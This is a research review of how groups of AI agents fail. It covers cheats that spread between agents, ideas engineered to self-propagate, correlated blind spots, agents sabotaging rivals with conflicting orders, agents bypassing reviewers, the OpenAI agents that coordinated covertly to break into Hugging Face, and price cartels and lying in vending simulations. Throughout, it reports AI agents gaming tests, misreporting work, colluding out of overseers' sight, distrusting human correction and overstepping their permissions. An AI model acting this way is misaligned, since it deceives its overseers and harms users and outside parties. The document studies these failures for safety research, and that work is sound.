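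An accepted cheat gives other agents both permission to cheat and a method to copy. Permission matters, because the sentence about acceptance raised cheating even when there was no example to copy. The method matters too, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats afterwards also cheated. Catching a cheat therefore doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

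Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and none of it was marked as accepted or rejected. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

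The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they continued in the same conversation. Agents that had seen an empty record cheated 32 per cent of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

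### Ideas that spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about a different kind of contagion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They used a language model to write and repeatedly revise messages designed to spread in this way, keeping the versions that spread best. Some messages promoted harmless causes, such as whale welfare, and others harmful ones, such as AI supremacy over people.

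The team tested the messages in groups of six coding agents and in long chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than two others at p = 0.5.

Both kinds of idea could spread, but harmful ones spread less readily. In the coding groups, Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models did not. Agents with no task or settled role were the most susceptible. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even against messages the team had revised to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded the sender to drop the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the risk as real but currently limited.

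Devotion to whales distracts agents from their own tasks, so having a task protected them from it, often because they got absorbed in the work and forgot to pass the idea on. A cheat helps an agent finish its task, so in the cheating study having a task gave agents a reason to copy it. The whale idea spread through pushy messages, which agents can recognise as attempts at persuasion, whereas the cheat spread through a record of accepted work, which looks like ordinary guidance about what the system allows.

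The results on warnings are more consistent than they first appear. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 per cent instead of 30. In small teams, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. These warnings worked because no official label contradicted them. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

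Neither study tested the other's remedy. Vaid's agents were instructed not to cheat, but they weren't warned that teammates' accepted work might break that rule. Adding this warning would show whether the protection that Papadopoulos and colleagues found also works when agents gain from cheating.

### Identical agents and correlated failure

Agents can also make the same mistake without copying one another. Anthropic saw many signs of this in the August 2026 study that included its pricing and teamwork experiments. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game together, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When one group was asked to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects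 ran into similar failures.

These coincidences are harmless on their own but can cause trouble when agents share a resource. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all sent requests at a very high rate, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than these did because they will have different histories and often different underlying models.

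Similarity between agents also weakens safety checks. Suppose five agents inspect a piece of software and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the agents are identical and see the same information, they can all miss the same faults, and the chance is then one in ten, the same as with a single agent.

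Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 1 per cent of faults are invisible to all five, and that their errors on the other 99 per cent are independent. For each agent still to miss 10 per cent overall, it must miss about 9.1 per cent of those other faults. The chance that all five miss a fault is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁵ ≈ 0.01,

or about one in 100. That is a thousand times worse than with fully independent checkers, and adding more agents with the same blind spot would not improve it.

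This is an example of correlated failure, in which many agents make the same error because they share a model, training or context. Yang and colleagues point out that shared models, sources or attackers can make agreement between agents look like stronger evidence than it is. A company could use different models to check its software, but they may still miss the same errors if their training was similar.

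Checkers can also lose their independence by reading one another's answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. Models were more likely to abandon a right answer after seeing wrong ones than to correct a wrong answer after seeing right ones. Part of the difference may arise because the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. Still, the result suggests that agents should record their own verdicts before seeing those of others.

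### Whom agents believe

A group can go wrong by trusting a bad source or ignoring a good one, and Anthropic tested both. In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Because the reports overlapped, its lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

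Anthropic compared the agents with a policy of believing every report and with a policy of excluding the liar as soon as two other scouts contradicted it. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between believing every report and perfect detection. As the lying became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

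The other test used a "hidden profile", in which each member of a group holds evidence that the others lack. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Ben. If the facts carry equal weight, every agent initially prefers Ann by three to one, but Ben wins by four to three if they pool what they know.

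Groups of four running Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than chance, even though they had the necessary evidence and a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of people have a similar weakness. Their members tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and either keep their private facts to themselves or stop pressing them once a consensus forms.

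Huang and colleagues studied similar problems among 15 "social" risks. Five involve manipulation for private gain, such as price collusion. Two concern biased group judgement, and five concern groups that fail to adapt their roles, plans or instructions. The other three are overuse of a shared resource, hidden messages, and information whose meaning changes as agents pass it along.

In one of their experiments, five agents worked in sequence on a treatment plan for a patient. The second agent recommended the plan that followed clinical guidelines, and the third, in the role of a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. In ten runs that didn't mention the doctor's standing, the final plan was always correct. In ten others, the last two agents, one of which was supposed to audit the plan, were told that the doctor was highly experienced. The final plan was always wrong in these runs,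 even though those two agents' instructions also mentioned that authorities can err.

The evidence that agents follow the majority is less convincing. In one experiment, ten agents assessed a false news story and a summarising agent gave the verdict. Seven of the ten relied on popular sources, and three checked more carefully. The summariser called the story true in 6 of 10 runs, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be conformity to a mistaken majority. But in four of those six runs, more of the recorded judgements were "fake" than "true". The summariser may have given more weight to the fame of the sources than to the number of agents on each side.

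Agents can also lie without being scripted to. In another of the 15 experiments, one agent relayed the values of possible targets to a partner that couldn't see them. Its main goal was to raise the team's score, and its secondary goal was to raise its own. In all eight runs it misreported some of the values, on average 56 per cent of them.

### Help that bypasses a procedure

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied agents that had no reason to cheat or lie. Pairs of agents worked on separate tasks in the same codebase, and each agent owned some of the files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer, which approved only changes that were safe for other teams. The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable and tested whether the file's owner would make the change itself.

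They call such a change a favour. The agents had no shared reward and no instruction to help each other, but at least one favour occurred in 58.8 per cent of runs in FavorBench, the researchers' own benchmark, and in 95 per cent of runs in an adapted version of CooperBench. About half of the favours in FavorBench followed no direct request. In those cases, the owner had seen a message meant for the reviewer and acted on it.

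Some FavorBench tasks were designed so that the obvious change would break software belonging to a team that wasn't present. A safe alternative always existed, but 43.7 per cent of favours on these tasks did damage. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was at most 1.4 per cent, while rates for the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google models ranged from 25 to 75 per cent depending on the conditions.

The favours count as collusion because they bypassed the intended procedure and sometimes harmed outsiders, although the agents were not trying to gain at anyone's expense. The same willingness to help would count as a success in most cooperation research, including the experiment in which OpenAI's o3 failed to help teammates even though it had nothing to lose by helping.

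It is less clear that the file owners did anything wrong. Their instructions required them to send changes to other agents' files through the reviewer, but an owner doing a favour changes its own file. Human colleagues might reasonably do the same when a reviewer is away. By default, the agents also didn't know about the harm to the absent team. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the written permissions didn't match the designers' intentions than that the agents were disobedient.

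Choudhury and colleagues tried to close this gap with different rules for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. By default, it did favours on 86 per cent of tasks. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced this to 61 per cent, because owners still noticed the requests and volunteered. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours, but agents that depended on a colleague's file then couldn't finish.

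When agents received feedback on which earlier change had broken another team's software, the share of favours on trap tasks that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent, and favours became slightly more common. A penalty for harm reduced the share to 24.1 per cent but also made agents somewhat less willing to help.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite fault in two teams that followed their assigned steps too closely. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received ambiguous travel or trading requests directly. When the same model served as the planner or order-taker at the front of a team, it guessed what the user meant and never asked. The experiment ran each condition only three times, and giving the model a narrow role may have contributed to the change as much as giving it teammates.

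### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting orders. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, in some cases while disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

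- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to stop.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. In many successful runs, the agents realised that their rivals were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide.

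In some runs, however, Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview made peace only after winning by force. A more capable model can lock out its rivals faster, so a high rate of truces doesn't mean that the model did no harm beforehand. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and willingness to cooperate are separate qualities.

A truce may also fail the people who instructed the agents. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. A safety researcher would point out that the agents settled a question that belonged to their principals. For cooperation research, the same outcome looks like a success, because the agents found a commitment that ended a wasteful conflict.

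A mediator can help agents reach agreement, at least according to the mediator's own scores. Huang and colleagues had three agents with conflicting cultural demands plan a festival. When a fourth agent only summarised their positions, one of three runs reached the target score for agreement. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs did. But the fourth agent awarded the scores, so in the second condition it was judging the results of its own proposals.

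### Trust, suspicion and the limits of the set-ups

Agents have to act on what others tell them in order to cooperate, but safety often depends on their refusing to. Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can be right. A more sceptical agent will be better at resisting a scout that lies, but it may also dismiss the only colleague who has the decisive fact.

Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so the conflict is not absolute. One reason may be that an agent can tell the two situations apart. The lying scout contradicted others about the same facts, whereas the colleague in a hidden profile adds a fact that nobody else has. An agent could therefore distrust contradicted reports while staying open to new ones. A liar could still invent a fact that no one else could check, so some claims would need outside verification.

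People deal with this partly through institutions. Anthropic cites courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness, and reputation, which deters lying. Some of the experiments suggest equivalents for agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents were less receptive to messages presented as coming from a social network, so trust can depend on the channel. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would make the label more trustworthy.

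Suspicion has downsides that safety experiments can easily miss. The infection rates reported by Papadopoulos and colleagues don't show whether the warned agents also ignored useful messages. In the fight over programming languages, suspicion contributed to the harm because agents mistook colleagues with different orders for saboteurs, and more trust would have made those groups safer.

The numbers also depend on artificial situations in which researchers blocked agents from succeeding honestly. Vaid's tests were impossible to pass without cheating, Choudhury and colleagues removed the reviewer, and Anthropic gave conflicting orders. The results show what agents do when they are blocked, but not how often they are blocked in practice. If one task in 1,000 had a faulty test and 94 per cent of agents cheated on it, agents would cheat in this way on fewer than one task in 1,000. But faulty tests,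 absent reviewers and conflicting orders do occur in ordinary work, and Anthropic based its conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

Vaid compared cheats that agents had written with cheats that the experimenters had written. Other agents copied the agents' versions in 48 of 84 cases and the experimenters' versions in only 11. Studies that rely on scripted bad examples may therefore underestimate how easily real ones spread.

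## Evidence from deployed agents and incidents

To learn whether the failures seen in experiments also arise on their own, researchers have to observe agents that use real tools, run for weeks or months, and interact with people and other agents that nobody selected for an experiment. In the largest case so far, the agents' developer had tried to keep them from interacting with each other.

Observation has weaknesses that experiments can avoid. Observers usually have no comparison group, so they can't tell what the same agents would have done alone. Nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, so a list of failures gives no failure rate. The records may also be wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 reported incidents involving AI agents against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 of the records, and sources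 contradicted two more. In one case, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed it to human error.

Of the 199 incidents that qualified for the next stage of one study, only 8 came from multi-agent settings. This low count doesn't show that groups of agents rarely fail, because nobody knows how many groups are deployed.

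### Two weeks with live assistants

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six personal assistants for the study *Agents of Chaos*. The assistants used OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model tools, long-term memory and messaging accounts. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account and its own virtual computer, and could talk to people and other agents on Discord. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

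The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches. In one case, an agent cooperated with a stranger at its owner's expense. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation, it reset its whole email set-up. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents passed unsafe practices or libellous claims to one another, got stuck in loops, or reported that they had finished tasks when they had not.

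The agents also resisted some attacks. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes two agents that correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. However, both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have compromised, and then treated their agreement as further confirmation. The same reasoning would have failed if the sign had been false. Agreement among five software checkers is similarly weak evidence if they all have the same blind spot.

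Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not how common they are. Their setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give strangers direct access to an agent. Although the agents ran day and night, people prompted most of their actions. The agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work unprompted, even when their owners told them to act autonomously.

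### Months in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have more freedom and much more time. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, started the Village with four agents running for two hours a day. The Village now has 27 agents, from several developers, for eight hours a day. Each has its own virtual computer and a memory file, and they share a group chat, email and documents. They usually spend one to three weeks on a common goal, such as reducing global poverty or opening online shops. Kozobarich followed their work as an outside observer.

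Many of the Village's problems begin with memory. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. Agents often catch their mistakes within a session by checking their logs, but later they may have only the conclusion, without the doubts. A single agent could have this problem too, but in a group, other agents pick up the error and build on it.

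During the poverty project, for example, the agents built a website that helps people check whether they qualify for benefits. They offered it to charities, and Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this reply as a sign of support. By the end of the project, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. These messages misled the people who received them, though possibly none of the agents intended to lie.

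Agreement also caused trouble in planning. When the agents could ask people to do tasks in the physical world, one suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the others had praised the idea and added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a relay across 24 time zones, until the project was too big to carry out. Each addition made some sense given the previous ones, and no agent argued for stopping.

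The agents could also be too suspicious. In a game with secret saboteurs, they voted out GPT-5 after another agent claimed to find a hidden message in its badly indented code. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so, the others began to doubt their own records, even though one of them had produced the logs.

The agents also sometimes distrusted correction by people, which is more worrying for safety. They once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took this for an attempt to deceive them, and a later history of the Village praised them for trusting their shared experience over official statements. Human oversight works less well if a group of agents decides collectively whether to accept a correction.

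The Village has also had successes. While raising money for Doctors Without Borders, the agents realised that donors might not trust a campaign run by AI. They sent people to official donation pages and public receipts, so that nobody had to take an agent's word for where the money went. This was a sensible response, but the agents then put more work into proving their honesty than into finding donors, partly because of rules against contacting strangers.

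Kozobarich chose these episodes because they are revealing, and the Village has no single agents pursuing the same goals to compare against. But the episodes show that some effects found in the laboratory, such as false claims gaining strength as agents repeat them, also occur when nobody plants the false claim.

### Unauthorised cooperation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages without permission, and about 700 of those helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of the non-profit evaluator's staff carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents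 involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Judged only by how they treated one another, the agents were very cooperative. In about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, passed unfinished projects to successors, and developed rules for pausing or vetoing an action. One agent became a coordinator, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments whose results only the others could use.

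METR noticed no free-riding, which is surprising given how often reasoning models did it in the public-goods game. One likely reason is that many of these agents believed their own tasks were impossible, so they had little to lose by spending their remaining effort on the group. When others pressed one agent to give up its own run, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

This cooperation was also collusion, and it was often clumsy. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step. The effort did not improve their test scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to satisfy a grading rule that OpenAI did not apply. Hundreds of agents, most of them copies of one model, wrongly believed that it did.

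*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats the incident as days of sustained, coordinated work and asks what such agents could do if people gave them a problem worth solving. The incident is somewhat encouraging, since METR judged that the group reached several intermediate results that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached. But METR had no such agent for comparison, and the group had not reached its main goal by the end of the period METR studied.

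OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds and that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing an outsider, asked the group for consent, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it. The group's own rules could therefore sometimes restrain it. However, in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

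### Where the habit of cooperating may have come from

OpenAI trains its agents to work together on some tasks, using a tool that lets them delegate work and talk to one another. In most other training and testing, it intends them to work alone. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from this multi-agent training, in which they had learned to work with others on a shared task, and started working without the tool with agents that had different tasks.

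If this is right, the training taught agents to cooperate but did not teach them when cooperation was allowed. Some of the prosocial agents in Melting Pot had a related weakness, because they had learned to cooperate regardless of who their partners were.

Several facts fit OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI trained the research model for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other things, according to the news site CyberScoop's account of the company's technical report. OpenAI also found rare cases of unauthorised communication during training, and the more severe forms became more common over one training run that contributed to the model.

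An outside experiment gives the explanation some further support. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, placed publicly available models in a simplified version of the situation. The models seldom asked other agents for help, but they did so much more often after the researchers added a sentence saying that the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents. Slocum and colleagues call this crude evidence. Telling a model that it has been trained to collaborate is different from actually training it, and the models may have read the sentence as permission.

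Direct reinforcement may also explain part of the behaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' training overlapped with a period when an earlier unauthorised message board existed. If using that board helped agents earn rewards, training would have reinforced unauthorised contact itself. Generalisation would then explain why the first agents tried such contact, and reinforcement would explain why it became more common.

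Any company that trains agents to work in teams may see the same behaviour if generalisation is enough to produce it. But if the habit needs reinforcement, a company could do a lot to prevent it by making sure that training never rewards unauthorised contact. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents could provide evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported that they had also coordinated across test runs, though Anderson considers their case less serious. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, and that confirming this would help to show how readily the behaviour emerges.

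A direct test of OpenAI's explanation would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them with the collaboration tool, and compare how often each contacts other agents without permission. No outsider has yet run this test, and METR's agreement with the company did not cover the causes in training.

### Did the group make its members worse?

Anderson argues that the group made its members' individual failings worse. Agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, which seems to have spread the bad behaviour. They also used one another's discoveries to do things they might have failed to do alone. In Anderson's view, contact with the group may have changed each agent for the worse, or the group as a whole may have behaved worse than its members would have individually.

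The reports by METR and OpenAI, published on the same day as Anderson's article, add to this case. METR found that of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised an action as unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Vaid's finding that agents copy a teammate's cheat once it has been accepted also makes such influence plausible.

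On the other reading, each agent was already inclined to cheat when stuck on an impossible task, and the group merely brought such agents together. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), yet 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Peer pressure can't easily explain this, because the agents had received their tasks before they met. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had been increasing during training.

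Wang and colleagues tested how the contact began. In their simulation, 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents worked separately, and half of them could not finish because another agent had received the key they needed. When the agents' settings mentioned a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents used it to ask for help. When the settings mentioned a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted anything, although the board was still running. Across all the runs, none of the 233 agents that held a key ever opened the board, so nobody answered the requests.

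The simulation suggests that agents start to seek one another out when they are stuck and can see a way to do so. A rule against messaging did not prevent this. In runs with the rule, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. That rate was higher than in runs without the rule, but the instructions also differed in another way, so the difference doesn't mean that the rule backfired. No working group ever formed, so the simulation can't show how a group affects its members.

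Anderson concedes several points to the second reading. He thinks agents were unlikely to find the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, in which case their peers may mostly have given them an excuse. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened refusals. It was also unclear how much alignment training the models had received. For these reasons, Anderson calls his claims somewhat speculative. He knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. OpenAI's report has since described agents that objected, but none that reported the group.

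METR examined the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It classified 97 as wanting access to the grading system or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group, with some agents in both categories. These motives seem to favour the individual explanation but do not establish it, because learning about the grading was also the group's main project, and an agent could have picked up that aim from the others.

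The classification is uncertain. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do most of the analysis. METR could not rule out that these agents had misled it. The transcripts also cover only a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of them.

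The two readings are compatible, and one agent gave both reasons: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." On the evidence so far, being stuck and inclined to cheat explains fairly well which agents came into contact. Being in a group probably explains more of what happened next, since the attack depended on discoveries made by different agents.

METR's transcripts can't show how much the group added to the cheating, because OpenAI selected them from agents that had been in contact with other agents. Adding transcripts from agents without such contact would help, but the comparison would still be biased if the agents that found the group were already the most inclined to cheat.

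A better test would return an agent to the moment of its decision, remove its peers' messages and let it decide again. Chidichimo (2026) developed such a method in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*. In one experiment, agents exchanged reports before deploying software, and some broke a rule by switching off a security log. Chidichimo reran 485 of these violations without the messages that seemed to support them, and the violation rate fell from 98 to 9 per cent.

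Researchers have to choose carefully which messages to delete. In 61 per cent of the 485 cases, several messages each gave enough support on their own. Deleting only the most important message in those cases left the violation rate at 93 per cent, so a researcher who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the messages hardly mattered. The OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, many of them probably just as repetitive.

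Their messages also contained encouragement and technical help. An agent that lost all of them might stop only because it no longer knew how to continue. To see which made the difference, researchers would need to remove the encouragement and keep the technical help, then do the reverse. For now, nobody can run this test on the model that drove the incident, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to research, including by its own staff. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but only about one in twenty of the agents involved ran on it.

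## Trials of changes to training and rules

A company whose agents collude or fight can change how it trains them. Whoever runs the place where agents interact, such as a market or a shared codebase, can change its rules. Trials of both remedies suggest that fixing one failure sometimes makes another worse.

### Three ways to train agents together

Anderson distinguishes three ways of training agents in groups and expects different hazards from each.

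In fully cooperative training, agents learn to work as helpers for a lead agent. This teaches them to defer, which suits a team with one principal. But an agent that readily drops its own task for one a group gives it is also easy to draw into collusion, and OpenAI thinks this kind of training contributed to its agents' unauthorised contacts. Helpers also learn to keep their messages short because they have limited tokens and turns, and people may find the resulting shorthand hard to monitor.

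If a team shares one reward, an idle agent benefits from the others' work. Developers could instead reward each agent for its own contribution, but then agents gain by looking productive. Suppose three agents do equal work and split 30 points according to a grader's view of who did what. An agent that convinces the grader it did half the work gets 15 points instead of 10, even though the team's work is no better. Anderson expects such training to encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. Agents might also disguise their contributions so that others can't take credit for them. He cites no observed case, so this is the most speculative of his predictions.

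Competitive training rewards agents for doing well against others. Anderson expects it to teach agents to exploit others and seek power over rivals, which would lead to conflict. He also suspects that agents trained to resist manipulation by rivals will hold on to their goals more strongly when a person tries to correct them.

Adding an AI grader that penalises bad behaviour may not solve these problems. Anderson argues that as long as the behaviour helps agents earn high rewards, training will push them to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it from the grader.

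### A simulated year of selling drinks

The evidence is best for competitive training, and much of it comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Its Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, manages stock and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can message and trade with each other. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so the agents face much the same temptation as the two sellers.

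Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs also found cartels and deception with Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Between them, the three models lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The version for Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company.

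Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the lying and power-seeking then disappeared, while the price-fixing only became less frequent. The new model also earned much less. Anderson's statement that the bad behaviours disappeared is therefore only partly right.

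| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lying and power-seeking | Yes | None found |
| Price-fixing | Yes | Yes, but less often |
| Final balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Final balance, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Some of the lost income looks like a side effect of removing the training. Opus 4.8 had become less willing to exploit others, but apparently also easier to exploit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". Anthropic also attributes the weaker results to scams and poor negotiation.

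But Opus 4.8 had other faults that had little to do with honesty. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At maximum effort it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory more often and probably lost more information. The results at high effort are therefore a better guide to the cost of the change. The balance fell by 27 per cent at high effort, compared with 73 per cent at maximum effort.

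The two models are also successive releases that may differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of the business and robustness training, Anthropic would have to train two copies of one model, only one with that training, and run both in the Arena. It would need to measure the harm each copy did and the money each lost to cheats.

Collusion returned in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs with Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but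 email volume does not fully explain the gap, because the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls it the company's most aligned so far on an automated behavioural audit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, despite this result, the model invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in Andon Labs' tests. It paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

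Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. A cooperation researcher would consider it an unreliable partner, but if the truces were agreements to keep prices up, its customers benefited each time it broke one.

Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical. Blaming that work for the relapse would be a guess. The results also don't show that an agent has to misbehave to make a profit, since Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in the Arena, including GPT-5.5, which had turned down every offer to collude.

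### Fines for dividing a market

Unlike changes to training, changes to the rules can work on agents whatever their developers taught them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in the simulated market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where two firms make two products and choose how much of each to produce. If the firms together make Q units of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2. One firm makes the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

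If a firm's unit cost for a product is c and its rival makes r units, the firm's most profitable output is 100 − c − r/2. Solving this for both firms gives the competitive equilibrium, which we can compare with a deal in which each firm leaves one product to the other.

| | Competitive equilibrium | Market fully divided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's output of its cheaper product | 46.7 | 60 |
| Firm's output of the other product | 26.7 | 0 |
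| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score depends on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a firm's cheaper product makes up 64 per cent of its output. A share above about 84 per cent is enough for a score of 4.

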